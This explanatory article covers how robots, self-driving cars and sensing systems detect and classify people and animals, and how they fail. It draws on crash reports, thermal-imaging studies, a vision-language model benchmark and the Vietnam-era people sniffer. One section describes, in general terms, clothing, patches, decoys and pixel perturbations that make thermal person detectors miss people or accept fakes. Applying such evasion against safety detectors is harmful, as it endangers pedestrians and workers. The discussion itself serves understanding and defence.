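# When robots mistake people for objects, threats or prey: how autonomous machines classify living beings and how they fail

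## How a machine decides that something is alive, and what it does next

Self-driving cars, factory and delivery robots, robot mowers, sentry guns and pest-killing machines all have to tell living bodies from everything else, whether to avoid them or to find them. No sensor measures life or personhood directly, so engineers rely on a sensory signature, a measurable sign such as heat, odour, shape or movement from which a machine infers what kind of thing is present. Infrared cameras respond to warmth, radar can pick up the small movements of breathing and heartbeat, chemical sensors react to carbon dioxide in exhaled air, and software searches ordinary camera images for human outlines. Any of these signs can mislead. For example, software that looks for human outlines can mistake a shop mannequin for a person or miss a child in a dinosaur costume.

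The machine then acts on what it has inferred. It may brake, steer around what it detected, carry on or, if it is a weapon, fire. Mistakes can happen at any of several points between sensing and acting.

### From sensor to action

In an invented example, a knee-high delivery robot is rolling along a pavement with groceries. Ahead of it, a four-year-old girl in a grey raincoat is crouching over a snail with her back to the robot.

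The first step is detection, in which the robot registers that something is there but not what it is. Its camera and laser rangefinder pick up a shape about half a metre high where the pavement should continue. At this stage the software cannot distinguish the girl from a bag of rubbish.

Classification assigns whatever the sensors have detected to one of the machine's categories, which might be adult, child, dog, bicycle, rubbish and unknown. The software compares the camera data with patterns it extracted from a large set of labelled pictures, and gives each category a score. If most children in those pictures stood upright and faced the photographer, a child in a raincoat who is crouching and seen from behind will match the patterns poorly. The scores for that child might be 50 per cent for rubbish, 30 for child and 20 for unknown.

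The next step is tracking, which links successive detections of the same thing so that the software can predict its path. The camera takes many images a second, and the scores vary from one to the next as the girl shifts her weight. The software has to assign all those readings to the same thing, because it can only calculate speed by comparing where that thing is now with where it was before.

The machine then predicts where the thing it has detected will be in the next second or two. This prediction relies heavily on the label, since a child may jump up and run while rubbish stays put. For a car, this step takes a lot of computing. *Waymo opens up about safety tech as autonomous cars face scrutiny* (Jones, 2025) reported that Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, uses both a fast and a slow form of AI to predict what other road users will do.

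In the last step, the robot can stop, slow down, steer round the lump or roll on. Its designers must also have chosen a default response for when no label is certain enough to act on. A robot that stops for every doubtful lump will deliver few groceries, so stopping is a less obvious default than it sounds.

In this example the trouble started with a poor match at the classification step, and everything downstream inherited it. The prediction "it will stay where it is" is perfectly sensible for rubbish. (Some systems train a single network to do several of these steps together, which makes the point of failure harder to locate but does not remove the steps.)

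### Why "see" and "recognise" mislead

Cindy Grimm, an engineering professor at Oregon State University, warns in Brookings' *The danger of anthropomorphic language in robotic AI systems* against describing robots in human terms, such as saying that the robot saw the girl and failed to recognise her. Her example is a manager who orders a robot that can "see" an apple and pick it up. The developers deliver a camera that detects red pixels forming a rough circle, a routine that estimates the circle's position from two consecutive images, and a gripper that moves to that position and closes. When somebody walks past in a T-shirt with a hot-air balloon on it, the robot tries to drive its gripper through the wearer.

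Anyone who had read the implementation could have predicted that, but the manager could not, because people associate "seeing" an apple with everything they have learned about apples, such as how they smell, that they fit in a hand, and that they turn up in fruit bowls and not on chests. The software only matches its input numerically against pictures, mostly taken in good light and from standard angles. Grimm prefers to say that the robot has detected an object with the appearance of an apple. "Red" is comparatively easy to pin down, but she writes that "detect a person" is "orders of magnitude worse".

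Her remedy is pedantic description, together with a list of known failures. The description works better for a red-circle detector than for a network with millions of learned values, because no engineer can write the network's rule down in a line. The list works for both, since a buyer can use a warning such as "untested on crouching children" without knowing what goes on inside the network.

### Misses, false alarms and rarity

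When a machine does not register a person or animal as one, engineers call the error a miss, or false negative. The robot makes this error if it scores the girl as rubbish and rolls into her. If it scores a bag of rubbish as a child and halts, that is a false alarm, or false positive, in which the machine reports a person, animal or threat that is not there.

Which of the two errors happens more often depends partly on the decision threshold, the level of confidence at which the machine acts on a label. A robot that stops only when "child" reaches 60 per cent will not stop for a girl who scores 30. With a threshold of 25 per cent, it would stop for her, but also for many bags, bollards and folded pushchairs. Moving the threshold makes one error rarer and the other more common, and only better sensing or classification reduces both. Designers can soften this trade-off by setting different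 thresholds for different actions, so that the robot slows at low confidence and stops at higher confidence. Where to set them depends on how serious the consequences of each error are.

How often an alarm is correct also depends heavily on the base rate, which here is the proportion of crouching children among all the lumps the robot examines. If they are rare, even a classifier that sounds rather good can raise mostly false alarms. Suppose (the numbers are again invented) that the robot examines 10,000 lumps in a month, that ten of them are crouching children, and that its classifier detects nine in ten of the children but wrongly flags one in a hundred of the other lumps. It will raise nine correct alarms and about a hundred false ones, so roughly eleven in twelve of its stops will be unnecessary.

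Suppose the same robot, with the same classifier, works outside a school, where 1,000 of the 10,000 lumps are children. It raises 900 correct alarms and 90 false ones, so ten in eleven stops are justified. A company that tunes its threshold on quiet streets, where staff are tired of needless stops, may therefore choose a setting that is wrong for a school.

### "Threat" and "prey" are roles

A thermal camera measures infrared radiation, a laser rangefinder measures distance, and a chemical sensor measures the concentration of a particular molecule, but none of them measures whether something is a threat or prey. A designer attaches those roles to a label by specifying what the machine does after assigning it.

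In 2013 American engineers demonstrated a radar that detects breathing and heartbeat through 20 feet of solid concrete, so that rescuers can find survivors under rubble. Detecting a living person is also a reason for a delivery robot to stop, and it could be one of a sentry gun's conditions for opening fire.

To have a machine classify a person as a threat, a designer usually has to add conditions about the setting, such as that the person is inside the fence and that it is after dark. A farmer looking for a lost goat could meet both conditions. The machine may correctly identify him as a person and still treat him as an attacker. A better camera would not prevent this, because the mistake is in the rule. The classifier may also make a different mistake and label the goat a person.

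People build some machines to seek out particular kinds of living thing and kill, catch or consume them. "Quarry" is a more exact word for these targets than "prey", which suggests an appetite that machines lack. A person could become quarry if a designer includes people among the targets, or if the classifier mislabels a person as an animal that is already a target. Fiction has mostly imagined machines designed to target people. The Mechanical Hound in Ray Bradbury's *Fahrenheit 451* (1953) hunts them by scent, and in Philip K. Dick's story "Second Variety", from the same year, small bladed robots attack living people who do not wear a protective tab.

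### Four ways to hurt someone

A machine can injure someone because it misclassifies them, detects them too late, doesn't check for people at all, or classifies them correctly but responds badly. These failures need very different fixes. For example, more training pictures of crouching children would help the delivery robot, but not a car when a parked van hides the child.

Wrong labels get more attention than the other three failures, and they can be fatal. In Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, an Uber test car's software switched between several labels for a woman wheeling a bicycle before the car struck and killed her.

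#### Too late

On 23 January 2026, at about 8:30 am, a driverless Waymo car struck a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary report from the federal board that investigates transport accidents, gives the fullest neutral account. The car had just dropped off a passenger outside the school and was heading north at 17 mph. Five cars were queueing in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the last one, went round its front and crossed quickly through the gap behind a Chevrolet Suburban, a very large SUV. The Waymo car braked but hit her with the area around its front right headlight. She fell, got up and walked to the kerb with minor injuries.

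Waymo stated in *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) that its system detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge, and that the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. Using its own peer-reviewed model, the company estimated that a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit her at about 14 mph. The last two figures come only from Waymo. The NTSB confirmed the 17 mph but gave no speed at impact, and its preliminary report did not determine the cause. Missy Cummings, a former senior safety adviser to the road-safety regulator, called on the company to share its video.

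If Waymo's account is right, the classifier made no error. The process from sensing to action started late because an SUV blocked the sensors' view of the child, and at 17 mph a car travels about 25 feet every second.

Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who specialises in the safety of self-driving cars, thinks the SUV was not the only reason it was late. In Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026), he argued that a careful, competent driver would have adjusted to the chaos of the school drop-off beforehand, or taken another route, and so would never have needed the emergency stop. He pointed out that young drivers have quicker reflexes than old ones but much worse safety records. In *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?*, he wrote that claims that a crash was "unavoidable" can be unconvincing once one considers how a careful, competent driver would have reacted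 to the risk in the setting.

The regulator is pursuing the same point. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), the notice that opened its inquiry, lists other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby. NHTSA committed to investigating whether the car "exercised appropriate caution". A car's sensors can register all of these surroundings. They are also evidence about the base rate, since outside a school at half past eight a child is far more likely than usual to be standing behind any given SUV.

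So Waymo and Koopman are comparing the car with two different people. Waymo's imaginary driver seems to reach the gap at the same speed as the car but react more slowly, while Koopman's reaches it at a lower speed. Waymo's own figures suggest that the lower speed would have mattered a great deal. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so a car that can brake from 17 mph to 6 could, braking just as hard, have stopped completely in the same distance from nearly 16 mph. This arithmetic is rough, partly because a slower car would also have arrived later, when the child was somewhere else. The point of impact was about 40 feet past the end of a school zone with a 15 mph limit. On that reading, the collision belongs partly under bad responses, because the car responded well to the girl but had perhaps been going too fast for the street.

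#### Never looking

Some machines move without using any sensor to check who is nearby. A likely example is the humanoid robot that kicked a boy in the stomach on 1 June 2026, during a martial-arts show at an amusement park in Urumqi, in north-western China. According to *5岁女童被踢掉4颗牙，运营方回应：是宇树机器人* (2026), a report on such accidents in the Chinese magazine 中国新闻周刊, many children stood close by with no rigid barrier in front of them. The boy was not seriously hurt. One online commenter quoted in NDTV's *Humanoid Robot In Clown Wig Roundhouse Kicks Child In China, Video Viral* was sure that the robot "knew exactly what it was doing".

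The robot almost certainly did not recognise that it was kicking a child, but it is unclear whether it was playing back a set routine. 林 reports in *有片｜新疆男童遭機械人踢中捂腹蹲地 網民：家長及景區皆有責任* that, according to the boy's parent, the park's manager was controlling the robot. Video of the show does not settle the question. 星岛头条's *宇树科技︱机械人新疆「卖武」失手 Side Kick踢低男童︱有片* (2026) describes the robot stopping and backing away straight after the kick, which could have been either remote control or the end of a stored sequence. The park hung up on reporters who called. If the manager was controlling the robot, it was the manager's job to look out for children.

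An accident in a shopping mall in Linyi, in eastern China, in March 2026 is a better example. *机器人表演伤人，谁该为安全兜底？* (胡, 2026), published by the business outlet Yicai, reports that four humanoid robots were performing on a stage behind a cordon. Staff repeatedly told people to keep back, but children climbed over the line to touch the robots, and a robot's leg hit a boy in the middle of a continuous martial-arts sequence. The rental company said the robot could not break off the performance in time once it had received the command. The company has an interest in how the accident is explained, and nobody has published a technical investigation. But it seems unlikely to have invented this explanation, since it amounts to admitting that the robot did not adjust its movement when a child was within reach of its leg.

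A better classifier would have helped only if the robot could also stop a kick halfway. Zhou Di, an engineer whom 胡 interviewed, doubts that performers should rely on sensors at all, because crowds easily block them and avoidance is unreliable during fast movement. He wants rigid barriers around any routine with kicks or arm swings, limits on the robot's force and range of motion, and an emergency stop within reach, which are also the precautions people take around a machine press.

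Operators can also make mistakes. In November 2025 a robot at a science museum in Xiangyang, in central China, kicked a five-year-old girl in the face and knocked out four of her teeth. According to 中国新闻周刊, the museum said the operator had misjudged the safe distance and mishandled the controls.

#### The right label and the wrong response

American school buses flash red lights and swing out a stop sign while children get on and off, and other traffic must wait. Waymo's cars have repeatedly slowed or stopped for these buses and then driven past them. The initial response suggests that the software correctly identified the bus and its signals but had a faulty rule for when to move again, though the regulator is still determining the causes.

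Waymo recalled more than 3,000 vehicles in December 2025 to correct the fault in software. *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, in The Straits Times, reports that most of the violations came after the date by which Waymo said it had corrected every car. The regulator has opened a further inquiry covering 2,895 vehicles. Waymo said it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026. The school district in Austin, Texas, documented 19 violations. In one, the car stopped briefly, then drove on while a student was crossing the street.

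## Recognising bodies by warmth

A living human body constantly produces heat, and some of it leaves the skin as infrared radiation, which has longer wavelengths than visible light. At skin temperature, this radiation is strongest near 9.5 micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre). Air lets wavelengths between about 8 and 14 micrometres pass easily, and engineers build most heat-sensing cameras for that band, known as thermal infrared. These cameras need no lamp or daylight because the body emits the radiation they detect. But ordinary glass blocks this band, so a thermal camera aimed at a parked car measures the temperature of the windscreen and cannot detect the driver behind it.

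### Motion sensors and thermal cameras

Automatic porch lights usually use a passive infrared sensor, called "passive" because it emits nothing. The sensor typically contains two small elements that produce a signal when their temperature changes. Manufacturers wire them in opposition, so the signals cancel when both elements change equally, as when a room slowly warms up. A plastic lens divides the view into strips, and a warm body walking across them heats one element and then the other.

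The resulting signal indicates little more than that some heat has moved. It contains no information about shape or temperature, so a dog or a patch of sunlight moving across a curtain can trigger the sensor. Someone who keeps still produces almost no signal, so the sensor would soon stop detecting the girl crouching over her snail in front of the delivery robot. The robot's own movement would also be a problem, because it makes everything shift across the sensor's view.

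A thermal camera forms an image from a grid of heat-sensitive elements, and the image persists when nothing moves. In *ThermoAct*, Son, Ko and colleagues (2026) connected a robot arm to a thermal camera that delivers 256 by 192 readings. Their software converted temperatures from 20 to 35 °C into 256 shades and then into colours from dark purple to yellowish white, so that a model built for ordinary pictures could process them. That range suits people because it spreads skin and clothing over much of the palette. But anything hotter than 35 °C presumably appears in the same yellowish white, so a mug of hot tea would be the same colour as a hot hair straightener.

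Cheaper infrared arrays have far fewer elements, so even posture affects whether the software registers a person. *Privacy-Preserving Detection of Post-Fall Lying Posture Using a Low-Resolution Infrared Sensor* describes a detector for people who have fallen. It registered a lying person in 75.6 per cent of frames but a standing person in only 51.7 per cent, probably because an upright body makes a more compact warm patch and so a weaker response on a coarse grid. When the detector registered someone, it classified the frame correctly 88.9 per cent of the time, a figure that excludes the third of all frames in which it registered nobody.

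### How much a body stands out

The Stefan–Boltzmann law gives the power that a surface radiates:

M = εσT⁴

M is in watts per square metre, T is the temperature in kelvin (degrees Celsius plus 273.15) and σ is a constant, 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ W/m²K⁴. The emissivity, ε, measures how efficiently the surface radiates, on a scale from 0 to 1. Skin, cloth, soil and leaves have emissivities close to 1, so the calculations here use 1.

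Skin at 33 °C then radiates about 498 W/m², and a wall at 20 °C about 419. The difference, 79 W/m², is what makes a bare face stand out. A jacket whose outer surface is at 26 °C radiates about 454 W/m², only 35 more than the wall, so the face has more than twice the contrast of the jacket below it. (The camera receives only the part between 8 and 14 micrometres, a little over a third of the total at these temperatures. The figures are useful for comparing surfaces, less so for working out what reaches the sensor.)

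If the wall warms to 33 °C, it radiates 498 W/m², the same as the face, and the face disappears against it. Clothes warm up with their surroundings, so they offer little contrast either. Engineers call this loss of contrast thermal crossover. Ground at 40 °C radiates about 47 W/m² more than the skin, so the person appears as a dark figure on a bright background. Crossover can also affect only part of a person. Against a wall at 26 °C, the jacket vanishes, while the face and hands remain visible as three separate warm patches.

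*What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?* (2026) measured how much crossover impairs software that detects flying drones. The smallest detector missed 31 per cent of the drones in ordinary conditions and 70 per cent under crossover. A somewhat larger detector did better but still missed 23 per cent in ordinary conditions and 56 per cent under crossover. These rates may not hold for pedestrians, who are bigger and usually closer.

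Elephants were harder to detect when they appeared darker than their background. For *InfraNet*, Dhillon, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) filmed elephants, people and domestic animals at three places in India. In the Chilla forest, at 38 to 45 °C, elephants appeared darker than the ground. A detector trained on visible-light photographs found 12.4 per cent of the elephants there. Running it on the negative of each image raised this to 31.8 per cent, and pooling its results from four versions of each image (the original, the negative and a smoothed copy of each) raised it to 76.7 per cent.

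So the images did contain enough contrast to find most of the elephants once the software processed them differently. The same processing cannot find a body at exactly the temperature of its background. Buyers also have reason to ask sellers of thermal person detectors what time of day and in what season they tested them, because a camera that does well on a cool night may do much worse on the same street on a hot afternoon.

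### Warm things that are not people

Thermal crossover causes detectors to miss people. Detectors also raise false alarms, because the heat a surface radiates depends on its temperature and emissivity, not on whether it is alive. A rock that the sun has warmed to 33 °C radiates as much per square metre as a forehead. A recently parked car has a warm bonnet, and a robot's own motors heat up as it works. Süme, Ponomarjova and colleagues (2025) trained neural networks to detect both people and robot arms by their heat in a shared workspace. This is sensible because a safety system that stopped for every warm object would also stop for the robot.

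Insulation makes a warm body harder to detect by its heat. On a freezing day, the outside of a good winter coat may be only a couple of degrees warmer than the air. A coat surface at 2 °C emits about 9 W/m² more thermal radiation than a background at 0 °C, a small fraction of the difference bare skin would produce. Thick fur has the same effect on an animal. Surface temperature alone therefore can neither confirm nor rule out the presence of a body.

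Shape helps identify a body only when the body covers enough pixels. In the roadside camera images described in *Image Processing Algorithms Analysis for Roadside Wild Animal Detection*, a large moose 150 metres away is about three pixels long, and a deer or boar one or two. On that scale a standing adult would be roughly two pixels tall and less than one wide, too small to show an outline. Contrast also falls, because each pixel averages everything within it. If a face fills a quarter of a pixel and a 20 °C wall fills the rest, the contrast drops from 79 W/m² to about 20. A nearby child and a distant cow can also cover the same number of pixels, so determining which is larger requires a separate measurement of distance.

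People who fly thermal drones can check an unclear warm patch by flying closer, but a car travelling at 60 mph cannot stop to investigate. In the survey described in *Estimating the density of raccoon dogs (Nyctereutes procyonoides) and water deer*, the operators interrupted the automated flight when a warm patch appeared and steered the drone over it. Some of the patches turned out to be waste material or another species.

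Some machines only need to detect a warm patch, because their task does not depend on what it is. The system in *An autonomous drone swarm for detecting and tracking anomalies among dense vegetation* looks for whatever has the most abnormal temperature in a forest and follows it without classifying it. In a test with six drones and two people walking side by side, 92.3 per cent of its detections were correct and it made 92.3 per cent of the detections it should have. It followed vehicles in another experiment, and would presumably follow a deer if the deer were the warmest thing around.

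### Telling people from animals

Software can recognise people well in thermal images taken at very short range. *ThermoCAPTCHA* (Paul, Hossen and Hei, 2026) describes a system that checks whether a website's visitor is human by taking one thermal picture from about a metre away. It recognised a person in 116 of 120 images and rejected all 80 images without people, 20 each of pets, vacuum robots, hot objects and cold objects. Its confidence fell from 0.91 at three feet to 0.80 at six feet, though it still classified every picture taken at those distances correctly.

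Twenty pets is a small sample, since a detector that wrongly accepted one pet in ten would still have about a 12 per cent chance of making no errors on 20 pictures. A face filling the frame at a metre is also about the easiest view of a person that a thermal camera can get.

Outdoors, Dhillon and colleagues give a much less flattering picture. Their results for people, using the four pooled versions of each image, differ enormously between the three sites:

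| Site | Air temperature | Who was mostly in view | People found | "Person" labels that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Konni | 25–30 °C | People, with some elephants | 92.0% | 91.2% |
| Chilla | 38–45 °C | Elephants | 70.2% | 24.9% |
| Trivandrum | 25–30 °C | Goats, dogs, cows and horses | 97.8% | 26.3% |

At Trivandrum the detector found nearly everybody, but about three in four of its "person" labels were wrong. This is largely because far fewer people appeared in the footage there than at Konni. The two sites produced almost the same number of false "person" labels (2,191 at Trivandrum and 2,170 at Konni), but the Konni footage had more than 80 times as many people, so false labels were a small share of its total. The Trivandrum footage also had roughly five times as many false labels per image, since the Konni footage is about five times as long. Dhillon and colleagues attribute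 many of the Trivandrum errors to things passing very close to the camera.

The team reports recall and precision (the last two columns) and counts of right and wrong labels, but no confusion matrix, the table that would show which kind of thing received which wrong label. Without it, readers can't tell how many of the false detections of people were goats. The decimals also deserve little weight, because the team took its images from video at ten frames a second. The 50,694 images amount to less than an hour and a half of footage, and neighbouring frames are nearly identical.

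The detector had also not been trained on thermal images. When the team trained it on their own, it did worse on new footage. Training on thermal footage does not seem to solve the problem completely. In *Human and Animal Detection Using YOLO Algorithms*, Ilham fine-tuned four modern detectors on thermal drone images of people, elephants, lions and giraffes, and lists small, low-contrast targets and confusion with the background as persistent problems.

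### The red deer study

A sensor can be good at detecting animals but poor at classifying them, as a study of deer shows. In *When One Modality Is Not Enough*, Markoff, Praschl and colleagues (2026) flew drones carrying a colour camera and a thermal camera over Austrian forests and forest edges, at a height of 30 to 60 metres with the cameras pointing straight down. They wanted to count red deer and sort them into adult males, adult females and young.

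The thermal camera was the better detector. On a standard accuracy score from 0 to 1, which also rewards drawing a tight box around the animal, it reached 0.741 against 0.562 for colour. A deer in the shade is nearly invisible in a colour picture and a bright blob in a thermal one. But when the software had to name the species, it correctly classified only 7.7 per cent of the thermal frames of roe deer, a small species, mostly confusing them with the larger red deer. From colour frames it got 92.3 per cent right. Adding the thermal data to the colour data made things worse, at 69.2 per cent. (These figures are for clear frames, after another program had removed those in which something hid the animal.)

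Sex was harder to identify, and the useful sensor changed with the season. In early summer, a stag's growing antlers are covered in velvet, a skin full of blood vessels, and show up bright in thermal images. By September the antlers have hardened and gone cold, and only the colour camera picks them up. The sample was small, with only eight adult males. The software identified two of them as male using either camera alone. Using both together, it identified seven, including three it had classified as female from each camera separately.

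The most important result for other machines is that no false animal was detected by both cameras. Over four flights, the software produced 94 tracks (linked series of detections), 43 from colour and 51 from thermal. Thirty colour tracks matched thermal tracks, and all 30 pairs belonged to real deer. Of the 34 unmatched tracks, only one was a real animal, a male that the thermal detector missed.

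To keep animals like him, the team also had a rule that accepted a track from a single camera if it was long and the detector was confident. If they had applied the rule everywhere, it would have accepted six tracks that matched no animal. Five of them came from one flight over dense canopy, where the software had confidently followed bits of background, though Markoff and colleagues do not say which camera those tracks came from. High confidence over many frames is weaker evidence of a living body than it sounds, because a tree trunk or a gap in the leaves stays put and can produce the same error in frame after frame.

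Some thermal systems can find people under forest canopy. *Aerial Person Detection under Edge Constraints* (2026) describes earlier work in which a drone found 38 of 42 people whom experimenters had placed in a forest, with one false alert along its planned routes. The system merged many thermal images taken along the flight path, which blurs the foliage and keeps the ground behind it comparatively sharp.

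### What a warm figure is doing

A machine that has correctly detected a person may also need to know what that person is doing. The usual example is a care robot in a dark bedroom. Thermal video suits this setting because it works without light and shows less of the face and the furniture than a colour camera would.

Robots increasingly rely on vision-language models, which answer questions about images or video in words, to interpret what people are doing. In *Failure Modes of Vision-Language Models for Human Activity Understanding in Thermal HRI*, Hu and Chen (2026) tested seven such models, none adapted to the test footage. They used 865 thermal clips of about 15 seconds each, in which 20 volunteers performed 62 actions. For each clip, the model had to choose the right action from 20 options, so guessing would score 5 per cent. Many of the options were deliberately similar.

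The models did far better than guessing, but not well. Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B chose correctly for 52.3 per cent of clips overall and for 16.7 per cent of those showing coughing, sneezing or yawning. Coughing was often mistaken for touching the face, and tooth-brushing for drinking. Between 51 and 61 per cent of each model's errors were within the right broad category, such as exercise or moving about.

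Some of the other mistakes would matter a lot in a bedroom or a corridor. Models labelled staggering as walking or turning, and pushing or punching as conversation. These mistakes are understandable because the software works only from warm shapes and their movements, and two people stand close together and move their arms whether they are chatting or their argument has turned violent. But a robot that acted on these labels would do nothing when somebody needed help.

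Hu and Chen tried several simple remedies on two of the models. Raising the sampling rate from two to five frames a second improved accuracy by about five percentage points, but raising it to ten added almost nothing. Cropping the video to the person improved accuracy by 2.7 points. False colour and stronger contrast hardly helped. Having the models reason at length before answering barely changed one model's accuracy and lowered the other's by 5.9 points, because it corrected 13 errors but introduced 30 new ones.

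In a second set of 118 longer recordings, the models had to list which actions involved which objects, and when. They identified 30 to 52 per cent of the events, even when timing was not scored. One model's list included someone stretching a leg on a stool, when the person had sat on it. The models correctly matched an average of 59 per cent more events when given colour video of the same scenes. That gap is a rough measure of how much performance is lost by working in the dark, at least for models trained mainly on colour pictures.

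Hu and Chen also tested abstention, a classifier's refusal to give a label when the evidence does not support one. They asked about every clip twice, once with the right action among the options and once with a wrong action in its place. Both versions included an option for "none of these" or "cannot determine", and they instructed the model when to choose it.

Qwen3.6-27B abstained on only 6.1 per cent of the questions that had no right answer, so in some 800 clips it named an action that the volunteer was not performing. RoboBrain2.5, a model that its developers had trained for robots, abstained too often. It did so on 98.5 per cent of the unanswerable questions, but it also answered only 3.2 per cent of the answerable ones, 28 out of 865. When abstaining was not an option, it had picked the right action for 36.8 per cent of clips, so it was abstaining on many questions it could have answered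 correctly.

The most balanced of the seven models, the small Qwen3.5-4B, abstained on about two-thirds of the unanswerable questions and half of the answerable ones. An engineer who adds "say so if you are not sure" to a robot's instructions cannot know which of these behaviours will result. The clips were staged, with a fixed camera and no robot acting on the answers, so results in real homes could be better or worse. Real homes would also contain many movements that are not among the 62 listed.

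### Hiding heat and faking it

Anything that changes the temperature of a body's outer surface changes its thermal signature. In principle, a person can therefore become less conspicuous to a thermal camera, and an object can become more like a person, as a chemical decoy can for a machine that relies on smell. Computer-vision researchers have made clothing and wearable patches that cause thermal person detectors to miss the wearer. These generally either reduce the wearer's contrast with the background or break up the warm outline that the software matches against its training pictures.

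Whether breaking up a body's thermal outline works depends on which classifier the machine runs. Reducing the contrast between the body and its background changes what the sensor detects, so it works against any software, but it is hard to sustain. The body keeps producing heat, which has to escape somewhere, and the background changes as the person moves. A surface that matches a cool wall stands out against a warm one. Software that looks for abnormal temperatures, whether hot or cold, could in principle flag a patch that is too cold for its surroundings.

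Paul and colleagues tested whether a fake person could fool a thermal detector. A printed photograph of a face showed no facial features in the thermal image, since the paper was all at much the same temperature. They also warmed a mannequin with a heat gun, but the detector did not classify it as human. The heat had spread diffusely, without the sharp temperature differences of a living face. Both tests took place at close range, where the camera picks up those differences. At 150 metres, where a moose is three pixels long, a warm dummy would not need a realistic face.

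The same team tested image files altered by a standard method that calculates how to change each pixel to push the detector towards a wrong answer. Among 20 images, changes of up to 10 per cent of the brightness range caused no errors, changes of 30 per cent caused six, and changes of 50 per cent caused sixteen. Paul and colleagues argue that nobody could produce such large distortions in front of a live camera. They did not test that claim on clothing, and a specially designed garment can alter large areas of the body's surface. The result is therefore little evidence of how well a wearable disguise would work.

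Developers can train detectors on known disguises, though this may help less against new ones. They can also add a sensor that does not depend on heat, but the result depends on how the machine combines the two. The deer software's main rule counted an animal only when both cameras detected it, which excluded almost all false detections. On a car or a factory robot, that rule would let a person go undetected by fooling only one sensor. It would also miss people whom one sensor failed to detect, as with the stag, even when nobody was trying to fool it. Braking whenever either sensor detects a person avoids both problems, but the machine will sometimes stop for something harmless, such as a warm rock.

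## Recognising people by smell

Leaves block the infrared radiation from a body, so a thermal camera overhead can easily miss a person under thick jungle. Air still moves between the leaves, carrying chemicals from skin, breath and urine, and smoke from anything people burn. During the Vietnam War, the US Army tried to find enemy soldiers from these traces with an instrument that soldiers called the people sniffer. This is probably the best-documented attempt to detect people by smell from a distance.

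### Ammonia, acid and fog

The people sniffer was developed from a method of hunting submarines. In the Second World War, German submarines ran their diesel engines underwater by drawing in air through a thin pipe that was very hard to spot above the waves. According to Reid Kirby's 2007 history of the people sniffer in Army Chemical Review, American patrol aircraft looked for the exhaust instead. Their equipment drew outside air through damp felt into a chamber, which then expanded. This cooled the air, and some of its water vapour condensed on the exhaust particles as fog. Crews disliked the method because, near busy shipping routes, they could follow a trail for hours and find a cargo ship.

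General Electric adapted this device, a type of cloud chamber, to people in 1965. Sweat and urine contain ammonia. The instrument drew air past a wick wet with hydrochloric acid, and any ammonia combined with the acid vapour:

NH₃ + HCl → NH₄Cl

The product, ammonium chloride, forms solid particles far too small to see. In the cloud chamber, water condensed on each particle until it became a droplet large enough for simple optics to detect. More droplets were supposed to mean that people were near.

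But water condenses on many kinds of particle, and the instrument counted droplets regardless of what was at their centre. *A Review of Some Experimental Measurements on Detectors for Trace Chemicals* (Shelton, 1975), an army laboratory's survey of such instruments, distinguishes sensitivity (the lowest concentration an instrument can detect) from specificity (its ability to determine which substance it has detected). The cloud chamber was extremely sensitive but hardly specific. An instrument with low specificity can still be useful. Shelton's example is a petrol detector that also reacts to other compounds. It works well inside a motor housing, where petrol is the only one likely to be present, but it might be no use for finding hoarded petrol in a city.

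The first army version, the XM2, was a backpack with an air intake on the end of a rifle. TIME's *Sniffing Out the Enemy* lists an experimental model at 24 lb. The XM2's main fault was that it detected the soldier carrying it. It also ticked loudly, a drawback when approaching a possible ambush.

The army then put a version called the XM3 in helicopters. It had two identical units running in different modes. The crew flew across the wind, about 50 feet above the ground or treetops, with two gunships behind. The operator first established a background level, usually 30 to 40 units on the instrument's scale, then called out readings in code.

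A reading was therefore meaningful only when compared with the local background, which varies widely. Shelton gives about 500 particles per cubic centimetre for the cleanest jungle and more than 1,000,000 for a busy city street. A cooking fire that added another 500 would double the count in the jungle but raise it by less than 0.05 per cent in the street. The XM3 worked better in the rainy season because rain washed other particles out of the air.

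### Buffalo, old camps and buckets of urine

In *Article on the people sniffer*, the journalist Beverly Deepe Keever reported in September 1968 from a base south of Saigon where an American brigade used the machine every day. An officer told her that it did not distinguish people from water buffalo, or one person from 500. It gave no clear yes or no, so the operator had to judge the dial reading. The officer joked that the people sniffer would win the war once the army had a model that could tell "the goodies and the baddies" apart.

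In the veteran's memoir *Sniffer Missions*, Elgin recalls that monkeys also caused false alarms and that a positive reading could lead to artillery fire on that location. Whether an army may treat presence in an area as proof of hostility is a separate question from what the instrument measured.

Traces also caused errors by lingering in the air for many hours, which made it hard for the crew to tell an occupied camp from one that soldiers had recently left. Keever's dispatch put the limit at six hours. People can walk at least 20 kilometres in that time.

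Opposing soldiers soon learned what the low helicopters were for. According to Kirby, they hung up buckets of mud and urine and lit fires to create false readings. Unlike a disguise against thermal cameras, which has to cover the wearer, a chemical decoy can hang far from the people it protects. The soldiers also stopped shooting at sniffer flights, because gunfire gives away a position and adds particles to the air. In response, some American crews fitted fake spray bars to make their helicopters look like the ones spraying herbicide, which usually drew fire.

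### Testing it with a tank of ammonia

The Army Scientific Advisory Panel asked John Baldeschwieler, a chemist at Stanford University, to find out whether the people sniffer worked. He tells the story in *John D. Baldeschwieler* (Baldeschwieler and Cohen, 2001), an oral history. He flew on several missions in Vietnam shortly before the Tet offensive of January 1968. An officer watched a needle bounce and called "Mark!", and the crew dropped a flare for an air strike or noted the coordinates for artillery. Occasionally they hit somebody. Baldeschwieler came to believe that the needle was moving at random and that the officer was reacting to something else, perhaps without realising it.

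Baldeschwieler could not prove that from a helicopter, so he recommended a controlled experiment. His team released ammonia from a tank at a measured rate, recorded the weather and checked whether the sniffer responded. Kirby dates the work to 1967, seems to place it in Vietnam, and reports that the sniffer responded randomly. Baldeschwieler remembered doing the test in the Florida Everglades a month or two after his trip, which could put it in early 1968. In both accounts, the readings did not follow the ammonia. Neither gives the number of runs, so there is no error rate to compare with other sensors.

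A rough calculation shows why. If a source gives off a chemical at a rate Q, and wind of speed u carries it away in a plume with cross-section A, the average concentration is

C = Q / (uA)

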